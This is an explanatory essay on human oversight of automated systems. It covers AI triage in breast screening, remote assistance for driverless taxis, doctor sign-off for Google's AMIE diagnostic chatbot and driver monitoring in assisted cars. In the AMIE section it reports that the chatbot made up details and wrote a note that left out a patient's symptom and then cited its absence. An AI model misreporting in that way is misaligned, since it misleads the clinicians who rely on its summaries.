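Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed these 204 cancers. That may be slightly too strong, because another radiologist read each mammogram independently and might have caught some of them. Radiologists rejected just over half of the alerts they saw, and only follow-up can show how many of the women in those cases had cancer.

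In PRAIM, the adjusted cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 5.7 to 30.8). The recall rate was about the same, at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without. More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that does not always progress. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, was not statistically significant. Overdiagnosis is therefore a greater concern in PRAIM than in MASAI.

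The adjustment was necessary because radiologists chose when to use the AI viewer, and some chose after seeing the tag. These radiologists worked quickly through the cases tagged normal in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because it had better tools for difficult images. As a result, the mammograms read with AI were not comparable to those read without it. The researchers learned of this during the study and had to change their analysis plan. They estimated how likely each mammogram was to be read with AI, given its readers and its tag, and gave the most weight to mammograms that were about equally likely to be read with or without it.

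The adjustment made a large difference. Before it, the recall rate was higher with AI, at 44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4, and the detection rate was only slightly higher, at 6.4 against 6.0. The researchers tried several other methods of adjustment, with similar results, and a placebo analysis showed almost no effect where there should have been none. These checks make the result credible, but they can't rule out an unrecorded difference between the groups. In MASAI, radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read, rather than choosing themselves.

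PRAIM's strength is its variety, with 119 radiologists and scanners from five manufacturers. It is also the closest large-scale test of the deferral idea, since the software labels only the scans it rates least or most suspicious. But the software's cut-offs don't depend on what a particular radiologist tends to miss.

### Leaving normal images unread

Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms that the software tagged as normal. Radiologists would have read 57 per cent fewer mammograms. The detection rate would still have been 16.7 per cent higher than in the group without AI, and the recall rate 15 per cent lower.

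The gain in detection barely falls because the group tagged as normal contained so few known cancers. Among 154,891 mammograms tagged as normal in the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers, about one in 7,700. To find them, they recalled 1,905 women, or about 95 for each cancer. Reading low-risk images therefore takes radiologists' time and leads to recalls of healthy women.

The calculation has two limitations. Like the MASAI breakdown, it counts only detected cancers, and the study appeared before the follow-up for interval cancers. It also overstates the time radiologists would save. They spent an average of 39 seconds on a mammogram tagged as normal and 67 seconds on any other, so removing 57 per cent of the images would remove less than half of the reading time.

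In 2022, the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, software that can report a chest X-ray as normal without a radiologist. In 2023, Louis Plesner and colleagues published a test of a commercial system for this task, using past X-rays from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals. The system classed 120 of the 429 normal X-rays as normal with high confidence, along with 10 of the 1,100 abnormal ones. It could therefore have taken over only about 8 per cent of the work, and about one in 13 of the X-rays it cleared would have been abnormal. The radiologists who originally reported the X-rays had missed more than a quarter of the abnormal ones, although they caught most of the critical ones.

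The share is small because most of these hospital patients had something wrong with them. In breast screening, more than 99 per cent of women have no cancer, so a much larger share can be low-risk. Calling a chest X-ray "normal" also means ruling out dozens of conditions, while a mammogram is read for one disease.

Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School argues that AI should read the cases it is confident about and clinicians should read the rest, seeing its advice only when they are unsure. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, his team ran a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The algorithm alone was more accurate than 78 per cent of them on one standard measure, but radiologists who could see its results did no better on average, apparently because they gave the results too little weight. However, a confident algorithm can still be wrong, and the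 study tested AI assistance rather than Rajpurkar's proposed division of cases.

### The threshold as a decision

An invented example shows why it matters which cases go to the algorithm. A programme screens 10,000 women, 60 of whom have cancer, and two radiologists read each mammogram, making 20,000 readings. The managers then introduce an algorithm and choose a cut-off that puts 6,000 women, 2 of whom have cancer, in a low-risk band. Two radiologists still read each of the other 4,000 mammograms, making 8,000 readings. Suppose each radiologist has a 50% chance of spotting a cancer in the low-risk band, independently of the other, and reads 50 mammograms an hour, the speed Lång and colleagues assume.

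| Human readings of each low-risk mammogram | Total readings | Hours | Expected low-risk cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8,000 | 160 | 0 |
| One | 14,000 | 280 | 1 |
| Two | 20,000 | 400 | 1.5 |

The first reading of the band takes 120 hours and finds an average of one cancer. The second takes another 120 hours and finds an average of 0.5. Whether these yields justify the time depends on the programme. One with a long waiting list might find more cancers by spending those hours elsewhere, while one with enough staff might see no reason to stop.

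The managers can also move the cut-off. If they widened the band to 7,000 women and it then held 6 cancers, leaving it unread would save 2,000 more readings, but 4 more cancers would go unseen by any radiologist. That is one more cancer unseen for every 500 extra readings saved, a much worse trade-off than the original band's one for every 6,000.

Whoever chooses a cut-off therefore exercises authority. The managers in the example decide, for thousands of women at once, how many missed cancers they will accept to save a given amount of work. The radiologist on duty usually has the authority to recall a woman, but cannot use it if her mammogram never reaches the worklist. Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, describe a "human-over-the-loop" arrangement, in which people have power over a system's goals and constraints. Those people need not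 be the clinicians who work with the system.

In the MASAI and PRAIM studies, the choice of cut-offs was spread over several groups. MASAI's software came with a scale designed so that each score would cover about a tenth of mammograms. The trial's designers decided that only mammograms scoring 10 would get a second reader, and they set the cut-off for the extra-high-risk flag after looking at local women's scores. In PRAIM, whose authors included staff of the company that makes the software, the cut-offs were set using older German data, to tag 60 per cent of cases as normal and trigger the safety net for 1.5 per cent. Women could opt out of MASAI, and 172 did, but they had no say in the cut-offs.

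Scarce resources can influence where the line between algorithm and clinician is drawn as much as risk does. In *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, another Swedish trial, women with a normal mammogram could join only if their AI score was in the top 6.9 per cent. The researchers wanted a way to select women because MRI scanners are expensive and trained staff are scarce. A woman just below the cut-off was not eligible for the extra scan, even though her risk was almost the same as that of a woman just above it.

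The division of cases between algorithm and clinician can also change without anyone deciding to change it. In MASAI, only 7.2 per cent of mammograms scored 10, instead of the intended tenth, so fewer women than planned had a second reader. Software updates have a similar effect. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of the program on Norwegian mammograms. The older version gave a score of 10 to 87.1 per cent of the cancers found at screening and the newer one to 93.5 per cent, with no improvement for interval cancers. A service that installs the update and still assigns two readers to mammograms scoring 10 will change which women get a second reader.

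## Supervising from a distance: remote assistance and delayed sign-off

Someone who supervises a driverless taxi remotely, or a doctor who is responsible for a chatbot's interview with a patient but busy elsewhere, knows only what the system transmits and may have many other cases waiting. By contrast, a driver who takes over is already in the car, and a radiologist who receives a deferred mammogram examines the image itself.

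### Remote driving and remote assistance

In remote driving, a person steers, brakes and accelerates the car over a data link. In remote assistance, the car sends a question and a person replies with information or advice, but the car's software still does the driving. Delay matters much more in remote driving. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from US Senator Markey's 2026 inquiry, cites research suggesting that a lag of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 30 mph, a car travels about four metres in that time.

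Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, uses remote assistance. Waymo (2024) compared it to phoning a friend. The company gave Congress a fuller account in February 2026, in one of seven companies' letters that Senator Markey's office (2026) published. Suppose roadworks block a taxi's lane. The exchange then runs as follows:

1. The software sends a request, and continues to make its own driving decisions while it waits.
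2. The request goes to an available agent who is certified for that type of question.
3. The agent answers the question or suggests a path around the obstacle.
4. The software checks the advice against the current surroundings, then uses, delays or rejects it.
5. The agent returns to the pool and takes the next request, usually from a different car.

Remote agents reply to a Waymo car's request in "a matter of seconds" on average, and Waymo told Congress that the software resolves most requests before the reply arrives. Agents do not watch the cars between requests. If the connection fails, the car is designed to find a place to pull over by itself, much as UN Regulation 185 requires of cars without a fallback user.

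Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistance agents are on duty at any time, for 3,000 vehicles that give more than 400,000 rides a week. About half of the agents work in the Philippines. The median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds to the American centres and 250 to those abroad.

Advising and driving are harder to separate than these descriptions suggest. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, although by February 2026 they had used it only in training. As a last resort, Tesla lets its remote staff drive a stopped robotaxi directly at up to 10 mph. At Motional, another robotaxi company, an agent might suggest two lane changes in a row to get past a blockage. Regulators count such decisions as part of the driving task, so the agent comes close to sharing that task, even though the software makes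 the final decision. This gives some support to the view of the safety researcher Philip Koopman, who in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* calls the agents remote drivers "in a very real sense", though not full teleoperators.

The passenger has less say than the agent. A passenger can change the destination, ask the car to pull over or call the support staff, but cannot steer or brake. If something interrupts the ride, support staff call the passenger through the car's speakers and say whether the car can continue. If it can't, Waymo sends a roadside worker, who unlocks the doors and gets in. The software sends its requests for guidance to the agent, even though the passenger may have the best view of the problem.

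### When the remote answer is wrong

All seven companies assured Markey's office that their cars would disregard dangerous advice. An incident in Austin, Texas, shows a gap in that protection. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US accident investigator, describes an empty Waymo car that stopped on 12 January 2026 for a school bus picking up children. The bus had its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent an agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus, though nobody was hurt.

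The software can check a suggested path against its sensor data and reject one that would hit a cyclist. It can't check a factual answer the same way, because it sends a question when it can't reliably determine the fact itself. In this case the car had already stopped correctly, and the human's answer made the outcome worse.

Senator Markey's office asked whether the agent lacked an American driving licence or had received out-of-date images. The agent was in Michigan, according to the NTSB, so overseas staffing does not explain the mistake. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so remote workers are not the only ones who make this mistake. The investigation was still open when the NTSB published its account in March.

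Austin's school district had reported other Waymo cars passing stopped buses since the start of the school year, and in December 2025 the company had recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software. Remote assistance offers little protection against errors the software does not detect. If the software wrongly classifies a bus as parked with high confidence, it sends no request, and no agent is watching.

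Agents are more clearly useful after something has gone wrong. The NTSB reports that after a Waymo car struck a student in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, an agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but the software sometimes sent a remote agent a request to confirm that it was safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests arrived in a "concentrated spike". The agents fell behind, and cars waiting for replies added to the congestion.

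The company's account leaves out most of the consequences, which city officials described at a March 2026 hearing summarised by the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA). More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. One car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The surge also delayed answers on Waymo's hotline for emergency crews.

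Stopping and waiting for advice is a cautious response when one car has a problem, but it endangers other people when hundreds of cars do it at once. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, pointed out that some of the stalled taxis were blocking each other. Clearing them may have required moving certain cars first, which is difficult when staff handle each car's request separately. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the episode an "operational management failure".

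Waymo's main technical remedy is to send its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". This reduces the need for confirmation requests, which Waymo had introduced as a precaution when its fleet was much smaller, and does not depend on hiring more people. The change is reasonable if agents almost always confirmed what the software was about to do, but outsiders can't check this because Waymo declined to tell Congress how often an agent's input changes a car's plan. The company has also set up a system for prioritising urgent problems and given its hotline staff more training. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the episode showed a need to regulate remote assistance.

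Emergencies other than power cuts also test this arrangement. After a shooting in Austin, Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) drew attention to the limits of remote supervision when a vehicle or the public needs urgent help.

### How many assistants a fleet needs

A simple sum shows why the queue built up:

assistants fully busy = cars × requests per car per hour × seconds per request ÷ 3,600

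As a hypothetical example, suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars, each car sends two requests an hour, and each request occupies an assistant for 30 seconds. That is 60,000 seconds of work an hour, enough to keep about 17 assistants fully busy. If the cars sent ten times as many requests, the fleet would need about 167 assistants.

Seventeen assistants are too few even on an ordinary day, because requests arrive unevenly. If requests arrive at random and vary in length as standard queueing theory assumes, a car would wait about 80 seconds on average with 17 assistants and about three seconds with 20. The three extra assistants therefore make a large difference, but only while the cars' problems are unrelated. In a power cut, hundreds of cars have the same problem within minutes. Requests would then come in at a rate of 20,000 an hour, and 20 assistants can answer only 2,400.

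The real queue would grow more slowly than that, because a car waiting for help doesn't reach the next junction, and its software may resolve the problem in the meantime. Waymo's 70 agents could answer 8,400 half-minute requests an hour, or 2.8 for each of its 3,000 vehicles. Whether that is a comfortable margin depends on how often the cars send requests, which all seven companies refused to disclose to Markey's office. Waymo said only that its rate per mile has fallen.

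A company can also limit demand for remote help. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, says it monitors how busy its remote staff are and will offer fewer taxis if they are overstretched. This is easier to do before cars set off than when they are already stuck at dark junctions.

### A draft for a doctor to approve

A doctor's sign-off can be delayed longer than remote help for a car waiting in a junction. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested a way for a doctor to supervise a diagnostic chatbot without being present during the conversation. They adapted AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a Google system that interviews patients by text and proposes diagnoses.

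The "guardrailed" version first takes the patient's history, then asks further questions to distinguish between possible diagnoses without telling the patient what they are. A second program screens every reply for individual medical advice, meaning a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to that patient, and rewrites the reply if it finds any. When the interview ends, a third program writes a clinical note and a draft message to the patient with a proposed diagnosis and next steps.

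A doctor later opens the case and sees the note, the draft message and the full transcript. The doctor can edit the note and the draft, then either approve the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. The patient receives no diagnosis until the doctor approves one, which corresponds to level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

The researchers tried this in 60 invented cases, with actors playing the patients. Each case went to the chatbot and to two groups of people, who worked under the same ban on giving advice. One group was 20 doctors early in their careers, and the other was ten nurse practitioners and ten physician assistants, who are trained to do some of a doctor's work. More experienced doctors reviewed all the drafts without being told who had conducted the interview, and another panel of doctors judged the results.

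| | Guardrailed AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Listed warning signs covered | 64.2% | 51.7% | 40.0% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Draft message approved, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

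The comparison favours the machine in several ways. The clinicians had no training in this unusual procedure, and doctors in particular are used to explaining a diagnosis as they go. The conversations were by text, which suits a chatbot. An AI program also scored the diagnoses in the third row. Vedadi and colleagues, who worked for Alphabet, warn against using the results to judge how well these professions do their normal jobs.

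The reviewing doctors' edits improved the quality of AMIE's proposed diagnoses in only 4 of the 60 cases and reduced it in 13. The judges thought the doctors had failed to edit the patient message appropriately in 26 cases. The doctors did improve the plans for follow-up care and consistently corrected details the chatbot had made up. Overall, though, the edited notes were not significantly better than the originals.

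This may be partly statistical, since a strong draft has more room to get worse than better. The reviewers and the judges may also have imagined clinics with different tests available. Even so, the trial gives little support to the assumption that a doctor's approval makes the diagnosis more accurate. The doctor's approval does keep the authority to diagnose with a licensed person, who remains accountable for the decision.

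### AMIE with real patients

A later study tested AMIE in a clinic, but under much closer supervision. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) recruited patients who had booked urgent appointments at a primary care practice in Boston. Between April and November 2025, 100 of them completed a text conversation with AMIE up to five days before seeing a clinician. This version was allowed to tell patients about possible diagnoses, with a disclaimer that they should discuss these at the appointment.

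A doctor watched every conversation live by screen-sharing and could stop it, for example if the advice might cause harm. None had to be stopped. The supervising doctors commented three times, once to correct AMIE when it treated a past operation as upcoming. For the 98 patients who attended their appointments, AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis in 88 cases and ranked it first in 55. Independent doctors rated AMIE's treatment plans, which neither patients nor clinicians saw, about as safe and appropriate as the clinicians' plans, but less practical and less cost-effective.

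This is encouraging evidence about the conversations, but it doesn't test delayed sign-off, because a doctor was present throughout and every patient was due to see another clinician anyway. The study had no comparison group, and it excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints. Live supervision takes at least as much of a doctor's time as the conversation.

The clinicians received AMIE's summary and transcript before the appointment, but in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, they reported having had no chance to read them. This did little harm here because they were about to question the patient themselves. It would be more serious in a sign-off system, where the doctor's only check is reading the file.

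### The sign-off queue

In the trial by Vedadi and colleagues, reviewing one of AMIE's cases took about 60 per cent of the time that doctors had needed for a full text consultation in an earlier study. Suppose that a consultation takes ten minutes and a review six, and that 100 patients an hour use the service. The same sum as for the taxis gives

100 × 6 ÷ 60 = 10 doctors fully busy

Without the chatbot, the service would need about 17 reviewing doctors. With ten times as many patients, it would need 100 with the chatbot and 167 without it. The number of doctors still grows in proportion to the number of patients, however cheap the chatbot becomes.

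A surge in demand creates a slower-moving backlog in diagnosis than on the road. If 200 patients an hour arrive for four hours and ten doctors together review 100 cases an hour, 400 cases are left over. Clearing them takes another four hours, even if no new patients arrive. Most people with a sore throat can wait that long, but someone with chest pain may not be able to. The service therefore has to identify urgent cases before a doctor has read them. Choosing the cut-off for urgency raises the same questions as triage in breast screening.

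The other way to shorten the queue is to review faster. At one minute per case, the same ten doctors could approve 600 cases an hour, but they would have to skip much of each note and nearly all of each transcript. Several reviewers in the trial found the work mentally demanding, partly because AMIE's notes were long.

### Utah's prescription renewals

A service can also stop reviewing every case. In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions. A clinician has already diagnosed the condition and chosen the medicine. The system questions the patient and checks the record to decide whether the patient can continue taking it. The pilot covers about 190 common medicines and excludes some riskier types of drug, such as those for pain and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

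Under the announced plan, doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the prescriptions go out. After that, the system can issue renewals in that class by itself, and doctors check a sample. If the system can't settle a case, it passes the case to a doctor.

Suppose doctors review the first 250 renewals and find no serious errors. If the true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)^250, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 1.2 per cent. The doctors could therefore be fairly confident that the rate was below 1.2 per cent, provided later patients resembled the first 250. But a rate that low could still mean up to 1,200 serious errors in 100,000 renewals.

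Sampling can detect a system that is getting worse. If doctors checked one renewal in 20, they would read 250 of the next 5,000, and with an error rate of 1 per cent they would have a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one mistake. But there would be only a one-in-20 chance that a doctor checked any particular mistaken renewal, and the check might come after the patient had started taking the tablets. At the 250th renewal, the doctors' role changes from approving individual patients' treatment to auditing a system.

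### What a supervisor of many cases can know

A remote agent joins a journey partway through, without having seen the previous minute, and has a few seconds to answer. The wording of the request also affects where the agent looks. Someone asked whether a bus has active signals will look at its lights and may not notice a child on the other side of the road. Waymo measures its agents on speed as well as accuracy, and measuring speed may discourage them from looking longer.

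A doctor reviewing a chatbot's case has more time and a complete transcript, but cannot examine the patient or hear hesitation in their voice. The note can also mislead. In one case, AMIE's note left out the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, then listed the absence of such pain as a reason an inflamed gallbladder was less likely. A doctor could have found the omission by reading the transcript, but reading more of the transcript reduces the time the chatbot saves. Several reviewers wanted to be able to phone the patient, which the trial did not allow.

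Someone who supervises many cases can notice patterns that don't show up in any single case. A driver at a dark traffic light knows only that this light is out, but someone who sees requests from 50 junctions can recognise a power cut and change the instructions for the whole fleet. A doctor who audits hundreds of prescription renewals may find that the system keeps overlooking the same drug interaction. But an agent who takes single requests from a shared pool sees no more of the pattern than the driver does. Someone must therefore be responsible for looking across cases and have the authority to pause the service.

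## Keeping drivers able to take over

A remote agent responds when the car requests help, but a driver using assisted driving has to notice the car's mistakes unprompted, even though the car may steer correctly for hours. Under conditional automation, the driver is allowed to look away but must still be able to drive well when the car requests a takeover. Automation may weaken both the ability to notice mistakes and the ability to drive well.

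### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic account of this problem is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discussed industrial plants and aircraft in which computers did the routine work and people stood by for emergencies. Bainbridge argued that designers regard the operator as unreliable and automate as much as they can. This leaves the operator with whatever the designers couldn't work out how to automate, which usually includes the rare, abnormal situations.

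The operator then loses the practice those situations require. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and corrects, and the output swings around the target. Manual skill and knowledge both fade without use, so someone who has spent years watching a machine may have become a novice again. Yet taking over usually requires more skill than normal operation, because something has already gone wrong. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants were relying on people who had learned the job by hand, and that later generations would not have the same skills. Today's drivers likewise learned in cars they had to steer themselves.

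Operators also need an up-to-date picture of what the process is doing. Some came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one. A Level 3 driver usually gets about ten seconds to do the same. A road is much easier to take in than a chemical plant, but a driver who has just looked up still has to decide with little information.

While the automation runs, the operator's main duty is to watch it. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could keep their visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where very little happened. Paid test drivers have the same limits, as the fatal Uber crash of 2018 showed. An automatic alarm can monitor the system instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

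Bainbridge thought it a more serious irony that a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then tells the operator to check those decisions. This problem applies less to driving, since almost any driver who is watching the road can tell when the car is about to run a red light.

She proposed letting operators work by hand for part of each shift, or training them on simulators. If a process was cheap to shut down, it should shut down automatically. If it could fail within seconds, it needed a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they should not build the process. She added that the most successful systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice at intervening. Buyers of assisted-driving systems, by contrast, get a manual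 and perhaps a video. UN Regulation 171, which covers assisted driving, acknowledges that no authority can guarantee that drivers understand this material.

### A month with assisted driving

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, has worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to observe people using assisted driving in their daily lives. Its *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) reports on ten people who drove a Volvo S90 for a month. By the end, they were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement while using the car's Pilot Assist system as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. These are corrected figures, which IIHS calculated after finding errors in how researchers had coded the video.

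IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes a larger Volvo study, with 29 drivers and less uniform results. The researchers divided the drivers into three groups by which software the car had. All three groups ate, groomed themselves or used electronic devices more often with Pilot Assist than without it. In two groups, distraction increased in the second half of the month. In the third it did not, but those drivers were distracted for more than 30 per cent of the time they used the system throughout the month.

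The same publication describes 14 people, all new to assisted driving, who drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. The car checked their attention only through a sensor that detected turning force on the steering wheel. Over just over 12,000 miles with Tesla's Autopilot on, the drivers triggered 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. About half of these came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough.

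Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26 per cent, while the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64 per cent. The drivers had learned to respond sooner, and the video suggests they had worked out how to stop the sensor's alerts without paying more attention to the road. Around the time of each alert, they increasingly looked away from the road, did other things and had both hands off the wheel. They also took their hands off again more quickly once the alert stopped.

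These studies were small and used cars that are now old, so the exact figures may not apply to a 2026 model with a camera pointed at the driver. They support Bainbridge's argument about watching but did not test her argument about skill, and a month is probably too short to test it. There is better evidence that skills fade in clinicians than in drivers.

### How a better system can be less safe

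In the introduction to Regulation 171, UNECE echoes Bainbridge in warning that "the better the system, the more likely the driver is to trust" it. The introduction adds that drivers may supervise less over time, and may even believe that the car is fully automated.

Some simple arithmetic shows when this matters. If the system's serious errors lead to a crash only when the driver fails to correct them, then

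crashes per mile = errors per mile × share of errors the driver misses

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an early system makes one serious error every 100 miles and its wary driver misses 1 per cent of them. That gives one crash every 10,000 miles. An improved version makes one error every 1,000 miles, but its driver has relaxed and misses 20 per cent, which gives one crash every 5,000 miles. The car crashes twice as often even though the system makes a tenth as many errors. The improved version is safer only if its driver misses fewer than 10 per cent of errors. A system that hardly ever made an error would be safe even with a sleeping driver. The danger comes from systems that are good enough for drivers to trust but still need supervision.

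### Whether assisted driving prevents crashes

In research published in July 2024, IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, found little evidence that assisted driving prevents crashes. Edmunds' *IIHS finds automation does little to make your car safer* reports the insurance figures, which compare BMW and Mini cars with different equipment. Cars with automatic emergency braking had 13 per cent fewer claims for damage to other people's property. The reduction was 25 per cent for cars that also had adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, and almost the same for cars that had lane centring as well.

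Insurance claims are an imprecise measure, since they include many low-speed bumps and people mostly use assisted driving on fast roads. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS therefore examined police-reported crashes in 17 states from 2013 to 2022, and counted only the kinds that assisted driving might prevent. Nissan Rogues with collision warnings and automatic braking ran into the vehicle in front 49 per cent less often than Rogues without them, and those that also had adaptive cruise control did so 54 per cent less often. Crash rates were lower still for cars with assisted driving, but Cicchino could not tell whether drivers had switched it on before a crash.

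This doesn't rule out a benefit from assisted driving, which may prevent some crashes and cause others. But the evidence is much stronger for features that intervene briefly and otherwise leave the driving to the driver. In IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026), the Highway Loss Data Institute compared bundles of these features on Mazdas from 2015 to 2023 and found that the crash reductions added up. Automatic braking and lane departure prevention already address many of the crashes that continuous steering and speed control might prevent, leaving fewer for assisted driving to prevent.

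Tesla has said its supervised system is far safer than human driving. In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) called the analysis behind this claim "weak and misleading", citing an investigation by Reuters. Fair comparisons are difficult in any case, because drivers can use assistance where driving is easy and switch it off where it is hard.

### US investigations of Tesla

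Tesla sells two forms of assisted driving. Autopilot steers within a lane and controls speed, while Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also makes turns and responds to traffic lights. Despite its name, FSD requires a fully attentive driver. NHTSA's main inquiries into how drivers supervise these systems are as follows.

| Subject | Cars covered | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot's checks on driver attention | 2.03 million | Closed in April 2024, after a recall |
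| Whether that recall worked | 2.03 million | Opened in April 2024, with no sign of a result |
| FSD in glare, fog and similar conditions | 3.20 million | Moved in March 2026 to the stage that usually precedes a recall |
| Traffic violations by FSD | 2.88 million | Opened in October 2025, still open in spring 2026 |

The clearest evidence about inattention comes from NHTSA's Autopilot inquiry, reported in *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024). Investigators reviewed 956 crashes and excluded 489 for reasons such as missing data or another driver being at fault. In 211 of the remaining 467, the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In another 111, the car left the road after the driver accidentally switched off the steering assistance. These were failed handovers, because the driver had taken back control without realising it. In the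 other 145, the car left a slippery road. NHTSA linked at least 13 fatal crashes to foreseeable misuse, and blamed a "weak driver engagement system" in a car that did much of the driving.

Tesla's remedy was a software update that made the warnings more effective. By January 2026 it had reached 98.8 per cent of the cars, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). But NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes of the same kinds in updated cars. It also notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse that part.

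The FSD inquiries concern a different weakness, which an attentive driver may be unable to make up for. FSD relies entirely on cameras. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which the system either failed to detect that glare or airborne dust had impaired its view, or alerted the driver only just before impact. Tesla thought an improved detection system might have affected three of them. Bainbridge had advised that automatic systems "should fail obviously", because a supervisor has no reason to step in when the system's difficulties are hidden.

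NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, which involved 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In some, the car stopped at a red light and then drove on while the light was still red. In others, it changed into a lane of oncoming traffic with little notice. NHTSA is asking whether drivers have any time to supervise such sudden actions. In January 2026, it gave Tesla more time to respond to the inquiry because the company still had 8,313 records to check by hand (NHTSA, 2026).

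Crashes do not all have the same explanation. On 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the driver was apparently using driver assistance, and that NHTSA had opened nearly 50 special investigations of such Tesla crashes since 2016. A month later, investigators confirmed that the driver had overridden Full Self-Driving (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*). In a fatal crash in New Jersey, by contrast, a Tesla ran a stop sign, and the company's own data confirmed that driver assistance was on (Lambert, 2026, *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*).

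### How a car checks on its driver

A steering-wheel sensor can detect force or touch. A camera facing the driver can track the eyes and head position, often using infrared light to work at night. Regulation 171 requires systems to monitor both the driver's hands and eyes. Gaze is the main measure of visual attention, but head position can replace it if the camera can't see the eyes or if head position shows a lapse sooner. The manufacturer specifies which areas count as relevant to driving, and these can never include the dashboard.

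The original 2024 version of the regulation sets the following deadlines for responding to a driver who looks away while the vehicle is moving faster than 10 km/h. The distances assume a steady 130 km/h.

| Time since looking away | Response | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | A request to look at the road, normally a visual signal with sound or vibration | 181 m |
| 8 s | A more intense warning, always with sound or vibration | 289 m |
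| 13 s | An instruction to take over the steering immediately | 469 m |
| 18 s | The car begins to bring itself to a safe stop | 650 m |

A driver's hands can be off the wheel for up to five seconds before the car must issue its first request to hold it, or ten if the camera confirms that the driver is watching the road. The warning must escalate within another ten seconds, and the car must begin to stop within ten seconds of that. Later amendments let some systems skip these requests, which makes the camera more important.

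If the car can suggest and carry out lane changes, it must also be able to move to a slower or emergency lane when it stops automatically on a motorway. If the driver lets the car come to an automatic stop more than once, it must disable assistance until the driver next starts the car.

A driver counts as attentive again after looking at the road for as little as 0.2 seconds. Under these limits alone, a driver could look at a phone for 4.8 seconds, glance at the road for 0.2 and repeat, watching the road only 4 per cent of the time. The regulation requires manufacturers to guard against repeated glances away, for instance by making the driver look at the road for longer, but sets no figure. The Tesla drivers in the IIHS study learned a similar workaround with the steering wheel within weeks.

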